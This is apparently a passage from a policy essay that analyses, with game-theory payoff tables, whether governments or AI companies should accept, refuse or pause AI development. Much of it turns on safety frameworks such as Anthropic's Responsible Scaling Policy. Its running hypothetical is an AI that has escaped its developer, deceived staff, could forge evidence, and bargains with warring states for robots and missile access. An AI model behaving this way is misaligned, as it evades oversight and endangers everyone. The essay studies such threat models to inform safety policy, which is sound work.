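| Anthropic's pretraining delay of at least six weeks | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities | 0.2% |
| 14-day wait before internal use | 37 days, to superintelligence | 3% |
| 60-day wait before internal use | 126 days, to superintelligence | 10% |

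Lifland's figures for the waiting periods look a bit lower, but they are for earlier milestones. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. The delay probably grows because each generation of models starts late and holds up the next. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the rough agreement between the two sets of figures is not independent confirmation.

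The estimates also differ in who waits. The 2 to 3 days come from one company delaying one training run. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. Gould and Bostock test the same proposal, which is for AI companies in general. Their 126 days is a delay to superintelligence, so it holds only if no company ignores the wait and builds superintelligence sooner. If Anthropic waited alone and a rival was 30 days behind, superintelligence would be delayed by at most 30 days.

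A's refusal has the same limit, because it can delay the AI only until C replaces A. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude. C might need longer than that to build a robot factory, but a data centre that already has guards could host the AI within days. If the AI can work for both countries and C was going to accept anyway, A's refusal might not delay C at all.

Slowing down can also slow a rival. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Similarly, if A enlisted the AI to design weapons, C's spies might steal the designs. By refusing, A would deny C those designs, at least until C got them from the AI itself.

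The opposite worry is that the rival uses the time better. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a blog post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker argues that safety takes money and time, which companies can spare only if they have a lead. If the leading companies paused, others would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks. Gan's model of a leading power and a follower gave a similar result. How a company pauses also matters. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang proposes letting developers keep training a model while they wait to use it, partly because better algorithms would accumulate during a pause in training and cause a jump in capability later.

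A could lose the war in six months, but it has no lead to lose in a race with C.

### Would C rather refuse if it knew that A had?

So far, C has eventually accepted. A's refusal would achieve much more if it led C to refuse too, which depends on what C would want if it were sure that A had refused.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither went ahead. If A and C are in one, C will accept the AI's help even if A has refused it. In a *stag hunt*, each side prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will too. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both stable outcomes, although the stag is better for both hunters. Fortune (2026) applied this game to the US and China.

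*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, gives a simple model in which either game can arise. Two countries each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. The winner of the race has a probability p of losing control of its AI, in which case both countries lose D. Otherwise, the winner gains W and the other country loses W. If both build, they are equally likely to win.

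Suppose a country that builds AI while its rival pauses has a probability p of losing control, which would do harm D, and otherwise wins a benefit W. Its expected payoff is (1 − p) × W − p × D, compared with 0 if both pause. Building while the rival pauses is therefore worthwhile only if p is below W / (W + D), which is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it.

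| What the two countries do | Payoff if p is 5% | Payoff if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| This country builds, its rival pauses | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| This country pauses, its rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

(The payoffs set W at 1 and D at 9.)

The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a country cannot lose to a rival that has paused. But the worse losing would be, the more confident each country must be that its rival will pause too. In the 20% column, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If losing were three times as bad, that figure would rise to about 62%.

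This helps answer an objection from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Its article argues that Washington and Beijing both understand the danger but are more afraid of the other getting there first, since the winner takes the whole prize while everyone shares the risk. In the model, the fear of losing can't make the game a prisoner's dilemma, though the size of the prize can. In a stag hunt, that fear can still keep both sides building.

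Other models assume different payoffs. Root's RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models a single round between the US and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth but each country sabotages the other. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, which the legal and policy site Just Security published in November 2026, Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. The second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that states can limit frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

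The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how likely a loss of control is, and partly about whether each side can check on the other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Even if Martin and Kelly are right about mutual restraint, it does not follow that a country should restrain itself alone, since pausing alone is the worst result in both columns of the model.

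A and C differ from the two countries in the model because they have a common enemy that is not part of the deal. In the model, neither country loses anything if both pause, but A still loses its war with B if A and C both refuse. Suppose C thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as the AI's help would be good. C would then want both to refuse whenever the chance of catastrophe was above 10%, and 24% is well above that. But A's leaders may think defeat nearly as bad as a catastrophe. Their threshold would then be close to 50%, and they would want the AI's help even if they were sure that C had refused, so C would have good reason to doubt any promise by A to refuse.

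### Whether to stop first or promise to stop

Amodei's essay rejects stopping but relies on influence through a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that safer practices are possible and others copy them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. This is some evidence that example works, though it comes from the head of the company setting the example. Copying a popular safety practice is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a new model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that leads by racing also prompts others to race.

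The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving wants a company to go further. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) replies to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander against campaigns for companies to pause on their own. In Irving's plan, one leading company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It first defines the pause to suit its own teams, then works with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition. Staff move to safety research and products instead of losing their jobs. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

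The last condition limits how much the company's attempt can raise the risk if the others don't join. Suppose that a joint pause would lower the total risk by 10 percentage points, while a failed attempt would raise it by half a point because less careful rivals caught up a little. The attempt then lowers the expected risk if the others are more than about 5% likely to follow. If the company instead stayed paused even when nobody followed, and this raised the risk by 5 points, the others would have to be more than 33% likely to follow.

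Many supporters of a pause prefer to start with conditional promises. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026) quotes David Krueger's plan, in which company leaders agree to pause if others do, then the US and China agree to the same, and an international pause follows, so no country has to stop alone. Irving doubts that this is simply easier. A company that makes such a promise must later use ambiguous evidence about what its rivals would do to decide whether the condition has been met, and companies tend not to act on that kind of evidence.

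Irving's plan only partly avoids this problem, because the company still has to decide whether enough others have followed. Rivals might also keep working and wait for the pause to end. In a stag hunt they would have a reason to join the pause instead, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would have one only if governments or the public pressured them.

Lifland recommends something similar for a whole country. The US would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei calls pausing infeasible and undesirable, and insists that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

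Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is closer to Lifland in principle but more worried about the practice. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was not writing on its behalf, argues that safety research takes time, and that if there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only by slowing down, anyone who rules out slowing down is planning to die in those cases. Even people who are unsure should want to "build the brakes", so that stopping is possible if the evidence gets worse. The world's dependence on a few suppliers of AI chips makes this easier.

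Carlsmith also lists ways restraint could go wrong. Algorithms are much harder to monitor than chips, and as they improve, any chips outside an agreement's control become more dangerous. An international body that approves each new step might need to see every country's secrets. Restraint could also concentrate power, give an advantage to authoritarian governments, or provoke a backlash that makes later restraint harder.

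A has a stronger reason than an AI company to keep the ability to stop. A company that resumes training can usually stop again. If A's leaders refused, they could change their minds later if the AI was still offering help, but if they accepted, they might not be able to back out once it was aiming their missiles.

### Three ways for A to refuse

A could simply refuse in public. If C would rather refuse as long as A does, this might be enough to keep C from accepting the AI's help. But C might not believe A, just as Ken Alibek and his colleagues did not believe that the Americans had given up biological weapons. C might also see A's refusal as a chance to become the AI's only ally, which was the best result in the three-faction game.

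A could instead make a *conditional refusal*, announcing that it will refuse for as long as C does and accept if C accepts. This would show C that the AI's help would not give it an advantage over A for long. But if C accepts anyway, A may have to carry out the threat, and both would then be allied with the AI.

In the earlier example, a is 10%, q is 80%, r1 is 20%, r2 is 30%, and both countries can have the AI, with independent risks. An unconditional refusal by A leaves a total risk of 31.6%. If A instead refuses only as long as C does, the total risk is 10% if C stays out and 49.6% if C accepts and A follows. A's threat to follow therefore lowers the total risk only if it cuts C's chance of accepting from 80% to below about 55%. A would do better to use the other half of Irving's idea and promise to review its refusal after six months, without promising to accept.

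A also has to find out what C has done. During a pause, AI companies can let auditors watch their computers, and the companies' own models have no obvious way to gain from a false report. But the suspect AI would gain a lot from one. It could forge evidence that C had accepted the deal, and A's promise would then commit A to accepting too, while C was still refusing.

Finally, A could refuse and warn others. It could publish the AI's messages and pass on the weapon designs, the robot specifications and anything that might show where the AI is running. This could speed up the search for a defence. If the rate at which a defence arrives rose from 0.3 a year to 0.9, the chance of one arriving during a six-month delay would rise from 14% to 36%. Warning others does not require C to trust A, because B and the company that lost the AI have their own reasons to search for it.

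A's desperation might even make the warning more convincing to C. Suppose C thinks there is a 40% chance that the AI is hostile. It also thinks a country in A's position would refuse help 60% of the time if the AI was hostile, because it might have seen evidence of that, and only 20% of the time if it wasn't. After A refuses, C should raise its estimate to 67%. With the payoffs in the three-faction game, a pivotal faction would accept at 40% but refuse at 67%. A rich country at peace could not send such a strong signal, since it would have had little reason to accept anyway.

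C might still suspect a trick, because A would say the same things if it had secretly enlisted the AI and wanted to keep C away. A could reassure C by letting C's inspectors visit A's data centres, though a country at war would be very reluctant to allow that. Warning C also gives B a good idea of how badly the war is going for A, and the AI might punish A for doing so.

The warning could also reveal the offer to governments that had not heard of it. That is a serious drawback if the AI has few ways of contacting them, but this one has already told A's leaders that it could approach C tomorrow. C would probably hear about the offer before long even without the warning.

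## Could a careful faction lower the risk by accepting before a careless one does?

Suppose A's leaders are almost sure that C will enlist the AI if A refuses. They have also learned that C's generals want to connect the AI to every weapon they have in the first week, and that nobody in C's government has the job of checking what it does. A has engineers who have studied deceptive AI for years. They would run the AI on a disconnected network and test each of its designs before anyone built it. A's leaders might then think that accepting is the responsible choice.

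This argument is strong if the numbers are favourable. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the AI is hostile, and that a hostile AI would certainly cause a catastrophe through C, but A's safeguards would stop it three times out of four. Then r2 is 40% and r1 is 10%. If a is 5%, q is 95% and only one side can have the AI, the total risk is 14.5% if A accepts and 41.1% if A refuses. If a catastrophe killed everyone, refusing would mean about 2 billion more expected deaths, so anyone who cares only about the total risk should want A to accept.

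The argument needs four conditions:

1. C really would be more dangerous with the AI than A.
2. A's acceptance keeps C from enlisting it.
3. A's safeguards work against this particular AI.
4. A keeps the safeguards in place when the war is going badly.

AI companies that say they fear AI make a similar argument for building it, and in late 2026 several writers were debating whether that argument is sound.

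### The case against stopping alone

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticises "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA), the view that people who take the danger seriously should stop work on advanced AI whether or not anyone else does. Alexander describes the view as holding that careful companies should stop, that their employees should quit even if they work on safety or think their company is better than its competitors, and that countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries race on.

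Alexander prefers a global pause, hopefully lasting decades, and calls this Plan A. Plan C is the fallback. (The letters are unrelated to states A and C.) In Plan C, the careful companies stay ahead of the careless ones until they are close to superintelligence. They then agree to pause for as long as their joint lead lasts and spend that time on safety research. Pausing this late would let them use very advanced AIs for the research. Just before a careless company would overtake them, they release a superintelligence that they hope is safe. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if nobody can get a global pause in time.

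Alexander objects that SURA's supporters would give up the chance to carry out Plan C for a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause, or none at all. If the careful companies stopped and the race continued, the careless companies would reach superintelligence instead.

Plan C's value depends heavily on how long the lead is and how much research fits into it. Alexander gives six months and two months as example leads. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), by the pseudonymous CA23, argues that Anthropic is in effect following a version of Plan C and will probably have a lead of less than one month. At the invented rate of 0.3 defences a year used earlier, there is a 2.5% chance that a defence arrives within a month. For a 50% chance, defences would have to arrive about 28 times as fast.

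Supporters of Plan C are counting on a speed-up of roughly that kind, because AIs close to superintelligence could do much of the research. Lifland is doubtful. The AI Futures Project, whose plans Alexander simplified into these two, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping on safety research. The US lead over China is much shorter than that.

Decker agrees with Alexander, partly because of timing. Decker thinks companies that paused now would waste their lead, because AI has no realistic way to kill everyone for at least the next three years. One reason is that the world is nowhere near having enough robots to replace human workers, so an AI could not survive a catastrophe it had caused. This reason is less comforting in A's case, because A would be giving the AI a robot factory.

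Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts what both see as Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C. They disagree about the effect of a small step. Shutting down every careful company would hurt Plan C, but one more resignation or public call to stop might help or hurt it, and Mowshowitz expects reasonable versions of SURA to help. Raising public awareness, for example, helps both plans, though it helps a global pause more.

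Mowshowitz also doubts that everyone has to work on both plans. It makes sense for the world as a whole to seek a pause while preparing for Plan C, but a particular group might do more good by concentrating on one.

The point about small steps is harder to apply to A, because A's data centre might be most of what the AI needs, whereas one resignation barely changes a large company's lead. A's leaders could take a smaller step by asking for less help and giving less in return, but they would still have let the AI in.

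### Which analogy fits?

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, asks what happens when every side reasons this way. He thinks Plan C has a much nicer tone than openly nationalist calls to win the AI race but amounts to the same argument, that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first.

Buterin uses one of Alexander's own older essays against the plan. The essay distinguishes asymmetric weapons, which work better for people who are right, from symmetric weapons, which work equally well for anyone. Logical debate is asymmetric, at least in good conditions, while violence is symmetric. Racing looks symmetric too, since more computer chips speed up a careless company as much as a careful one. Buterin suspects that in an ordinary conflict both sides have good reasons for thinking they are right.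 If neither shows mercy, together they can ruin the world.

Alexander answered that a mutual pause was still the first choice, and a pause among the most careful companies the second. Alexander accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree. But if people try their hardest to reach a bargain and fail, they should not then press the better side to surrender. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes the four comparisons that Alexander gave:

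- Both main American parties lie and include many bad people, but someone who thinks the Democrats are the lesser evil should not ask their candidates to drop out.
- War is evil, but Ukraine should not surrender.
- Everyone might be better off without nuclear weapons, but a country should not give up all of its own while its enemies keep theirs.
- Twitter is terrible, but if honest people left, bad people would dominate it.

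Pace offers four others. In one, a drug cartel is preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia plans to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartel and then restore democracy. In another, two countries race to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, one of them only to keep the other from getting there first. In a third, a social media platform is so addictive that it is killing its users, and a rival builds an equally deadly one, planning to fix it once everyone has joined. In the last, a company that works on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than the competitor's.

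The two sets of analogies differ in how dangerous it is for the better side to win. In Alexander's, a Democratic election victory or a Ukrainian military victory is not the disaster people are trying to prevent. In Pace's, the better side is building the same deadly thing as the worse side. Alexander's analogies therefore fit when r1 is far below r2, and Pace's fit when r1 is nearly as high as r2.

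But two of Pace's examples also make the choice too easy. Pace asks what to do about the second militia after the government has defeated the first, and asks the same about the second nuclear power. At that point q is zero, and there is no substitute to forestall. Alexander worries about cases where the worse side is still advancing. The deadly platform and the doomsday device are fairer tests because the competitor is still there.

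For A, the nuclear comparison is probably the worst of Alexander's four, because a country doesn't have to wonder whether its bombs are working against it, as a faction would with a suspect AI.

### Both sides may think they are the careful one

Suppose the AI also makes its offer to B, whose leaders want its help before A gets it. A's leaders think their own alliance with the AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and B's a 40% chance. B's leaders think the reverse. Both groups accept because they think the other side is more reckless and want to keep the AI away from it. At least one group is wrong, because A and B cannot each be more reckless than the other.

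Both countries may be wrong. If the true chance that an alliance with the AI causes a catastrophe is 25% for each country, neither makes the world safer by taking the other's place. If both ally with the AI, the chance that at least one alliance causes a catastrophe is about 34%, assuming the AI is 40% likely to be hostile and the two countries' safeguards fail independently.

A's leaders could allow for this by treating their own judgment as evidence that might be mistaken. Suppose the figures of 10% and 40% are correct, but A's leaders may have matched them to the wrong countries. If only one side can have the AI and B is 95% likely to take it after A refuses, accepting lowers the risk when A's leaders are more than about 52% likely to have matched them correctly. If B is only 60% likely to take it, they need to be about 71% sure. But if both governments would think themselves the careful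 one whatever the facts were, that belief is right in only one country out of two, so it justifies no more than 50% confidence, which is below even the lower threshold.

One side may still be more careful than the other. Both sides in a war usually think they are right, but outsiders can still check who invaded whom. A's leaders need evidence like that, which a careless government could not also produce. They might ask assessors from a neutral country to compare A's safeguards with B's. If they would refuse to let B have the AI even when the assessors ranked B higher, they probably have some reason for accepting other than lowering the risk.

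That sort of honesty can be difficult inside an organisation that depends on the answer. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes the problem at Anthropic, where Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team until about three months before writing it. Much of Anthropic's justification for pushing AI forward is that it doesn't trust others to lead, so the more charitable its staff become about competitors, the harder it is for them to justify their own work. Zarkesh did not recognise the full extent of this motivated reasoning until after leaving.

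Zarkesh also thinks that Anthropic's hawkish views of its competitors and of China have hampered cooperation. A could have a similar problem, because leaders who have convinced themselves that C is reckless will find it harder to negotiate a joint refusal with C. Zarkesh is one former employee who left partly because of these doubts, and people who stayed might disagree. Still, the pressure Zarkesh describes would probably be stronger for a government losing a war.

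### Does A meet the conditions?

The comparison with AI companies has a serious weakness. A company trains its own AI, so taking more care may make the AI less likely to be hostile. The AI that faction A would be taking on already has its aims, so A can only make it harder for the AI to succeed if it is hostile.

A also probably wouldn't be more careful than C. C has a quarrel with B, but nobody is bombing C, so it could spend a year testing designs. C also has less to hand over, which is why its alliance was slightly safer than A's in the first example. A's leaders would need specific evidence, such as the reports about C's generals, to conclude that C is the reckless one. B might be the safest host of all, because the company's staff there know how they trained the AI and have already caught it deceiving them.

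Keeping the AI away from C might be even harder. Plan C has the same problem. CA23 describes the last step of Anthropic's strategy as a gamble on a *pivotal act*, a drastic action that would end the danger from everyone else's AI. A would have to ask the suspect AI to take that action against copies of itself.

AI companies have not shut out their competitors by joining the race. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the technology, pressuring OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese companies better models to learn from. CA23 is critical of Anthropic but thinks it has probably also improved some competitors' safety practices. If both are right, a careful party that joins can make the others faster and somewhat safer. A might hope to make C safer in this way, but two governments that keep their deals secret have little chance to copy each other's safeguards.

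A's own safeguards might not hold, since the company in B had far better access to the AI than A would, and the AI still escaped. A would have the advantage of being suspicious from the first day, but it might never find out whether its safeguards were working. Decker argues that people will never know for certain that an AI isn't secretly scheming, because checking it would require other AIs that might be scheming too. Decker offers this as a reason not to wait for proof of safety, and points out that people also communicate without proof that they understand one another. That is reasonable for AI in general, but A has specific reasons to suspect this one. Even after a year without incident, A's leaders would not know whether they had contained the AI or it was waiting for the robot factory.

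The war would also put pressure on any safeguards that did work. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause alone under certain conditions. But Zarkesh credits Anthropic with letting in outside evaluators, delaying the training of its next model and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

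So competition can weaken some of a company's safeguards while the company adds others. A's leaders would face much more pressure than a company that might lose customers. If the AI offered to stop tomorrow's attack on the capital in return for a connection to the missile network, they would find it extremely hard to refuse.

A's leaders might be partly wrong about each condition. The following table starts from the numbers that favoured acceptance and makes A's position less favourable. It assumes that the two countries' safeguards fail independently. The row about A's safeguards applies whether they were weaker than A thought or A dropped some of them during the war.

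| What A's leaders got wrong | Risk if A accepts | Risk if A refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.5% | 41.1% |
| C's safeguards would stop a hostile AI a quarter of the time instead of never | 14.5% | 32.1% |
| C still has an 80% chance of enlisting the AI after A accepts | 37.3% | 41.1% |
| A's safeguards stop a hostile AI half the time instead of three quarters | 24.0% | 41.1% |
| All three | 35.4% | 32.1% |

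No single mistake in the table makes accepting more dangerous than refusing, but all three together do. A critic therefore cannot defeat the argument just by showing that A's safeguards are imperfect or that C is a little better than A thinks. As in the earlier calculation, accepting cannot lower the risk if it does not change C's chance of enlisting the AI.

The mistakes are also likely to occur together. If A keeps the AI on a disconnected network and gives it no robots, the AI has more reason to make a deal with C as well. For the AI to want to deal only with A, A would probably have to offer it the robot factory, more computing power and a connection to the outside world, all of which a careful government would withhold.

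## What happened when AI companies measured their risk against competitors?

A careful government might promise to keep its safeguards for as long as C kept similar ones. Several AI companies have written rules of this kind into their *safety frameworks*, policies that list which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards the company would then use. Some allow the company to weaken these safeguards if a competitor already has an equally dangerous model without them.

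The companies are applying the replacement argument to safeguards. If a terrorist can get the same help from another company's model, a company seems to achieve little by locking down its own. Because the companies publish these policies and keep revising them, the policies are the best-documented case of people using marginal risk to decide how careful to be with AI they consider dangerous.

### Which world to compare with

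In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen contrast two baselines. A *pre-AI baseline* is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the riskiest models already available. They found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a company may release a model. Suppose five companies plan to release models one after another, and each has promised not to release one that adds more than 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Compared with a world without AI, the first model adds 2 points, the second adds 4, and so on up to 10 for the fifth. If the companies measure against a world without AI (a pre-AI baseline), the second company has to hold its model back. If they measure against the riskiest model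 already released (a post-AI baseline), each model adds only 2 points, so all five companies can release their models and keep their promise while the risk climbs to 10 points.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, uses two baselines. A model crosses the policy's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it can replace a rare expert whom a well-funded team would have to recruit in a world with, for example, only the best AI models of 2023. But Anthropic may also argue that its own risks are relatively low given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose, which is a comparison with a post-AI baseline.

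Amodei's case for the "Race to the Top" uses another baseline, a world without Anthropic. A's leaders need a counterfactual baseline like this, but nobody can observe that world to check it.

Measuring risk against others doesn't have to lower safety standards. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Under this principle, a railway could not justify a dangerous new line by pointing to the worst one in the country. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

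### What a company would have to know

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of these references are indirect. Amazon, for example, compared its models with existing research and tools, which might include other companies' models.

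Meta's rule was the most sweeping. A model reached the critical threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies with equally dangerous models applied this rule literally, each could decide that its own model was not critical because the other company's model would be enough for the scenario to occur. This is the overdetermination problem from the three-developer example. It is unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

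To justify weaker safeguards, a company would have to establish three things:

1. A competitor's model has crossed a danger threshold.
2. The competitor lacks equivalent safeguards.
3. Weakening the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

It is hard for a company to establish whether a model needs stronger safeguards, even when the model is its own. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards while it was still working out whether the model required them. Judging a competitor's safeguards is harder, because companies keep some of them secret and outsiders can't always infer them from how a model behaves. Staff may also overrate their own safeguards and underrate a competitor's.

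The third depends on the kind of harm. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for total risk to stay the same. Each condition has a counterpart in A's case, where the suspect AI corresponds to the terrorist and the factions to the models.

| Condition | Misuse of AI models | The suspect AI's search for an ally |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Bad actors know about the competitor's riskier model | The AI knows that C would host it |
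| Low switching costs | They can easily move to that model | The AI can easily move to C |
| No complementarities | Using both models is no more useful to them than using one | Help from A and C together is no more useful than help from C alone |

Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. The first two are a bit more plausible for A, because the AI has already named C and software is easy to move. The third is very doubtful, because C's data centre and A's robot factory would probably be worth more to the AI together than either alone.

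Other harms grow with every careless company, regardless of what bad actors do. More people receive dangerous medical advice if two companies' chatbots give it than if only one does. Loss of control may work the same way. A second model with a 1% chance of causing a loss of control could double the risk, just as a second badly secured virus laboratory could double the risk of a leak. Models that escaped might also exchange code and strategies, making each other harder to control.

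### How the rules changed

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It has rewritten its rule about competitors twice and clarified it once.

| Date | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with government authorities |
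| October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| February 2026 | It keeps some safeguards whatever others do, but treats the more demanding ones as recommendations for the whole industry |
| April 2026 | It adds that it remains free to pause in any circumstances |

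The first exception required a developing catastrophe, while the second required only a careless competitor. Anthropic justified the second on the grounds that only a small increase in risk would be attributable to the company. The May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* was still presented as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

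Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that commitment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

The starting point matters because evidence about competitors is usually poor. When nobody can tell what a competitor is doing, the new rule leaves the weaker safeguards in place, whereas the old rule left the strong ones.

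Anthropic's current version contains two promises to delay, both about "highly capable" models, a category Anthropic ties to AI's effect on the pace of AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort, though not necessarily to delay, to match any competitor's better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor.

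Neither promise to delay covers a close race against a competitor that is careless or whose safeguards nobody can judge. That may well be the usual situation, and it is the one A's leaders face with C. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

The policy also makes the marginal-risk argument harder to use without disclosure. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because others pose similar risks, it has to report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the decision if the comparison plays a major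 role. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in absolute terms, as "low" instead of "very low", after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI introduced its own clause in April 2025. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the overall risk of severe harm will not meaningfully increase. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

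The condition about staying more protective than competitors is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it works only if companies judge each other correctly. Suppose two companies both have safeguards worth 10 points, and each underestimates the other's by 4. Each is willing to drop to 1 point above what it thinks the other has. The first company thinks the second is at 6 and drops to 7. The second then thinks the first is at 3 and drops to 4. The first now thinks the second is at 0 and drops to 1. Their safeguards have fallen from 10 points each to 1 and 4, even though both companies tried to stay more protective than the other. Rigorous confirmation is therefore the most important of OpenAI's conditions, and probably the hardest to meet.

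### The dispute over version 3

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that one company cannot control the total risk. Anthropic argued that if it paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also assessed what the old policy had achieved. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, which is decent evidence that a company's example can raise standards elsewhere. The thresholds were less useful for persuading others that a danger had arrived. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show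 that it was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also moved slowly. According to RAND, no one could yet reach the strictest security level the policy might have required.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also wanted it because the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so meant very expensive safeguards or a pause. There are signs that this was a real problem. On 10 February 2026, in its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was getting harder to rule this out confidently. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Two weeks later, version 3 dropped both the threshold and the obligation.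 The timing looks bad, although Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by the same model.

Critics replied in the comments on Karnofsky's post about the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it was later tempted to break it. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because they expected Anthropic to pause if the danger passed a certain point. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz agrees that the company broke promises many people had relied on.

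Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise, but had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. Karnofsky was also surprised that people gave so few specific examples of who had promised what. One of Karnofsky's earlier reports had suggested wording for an escape clause that would let a company abandon its commitments if a less careful competitor was close to overtaking it. The critic who had spoken to the employees replied that none of them had described the policy as depending on what other companies did.

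One commenter in this quarrel argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. C's leaders could raise the same objection if A promised to refuse for as long as C does.

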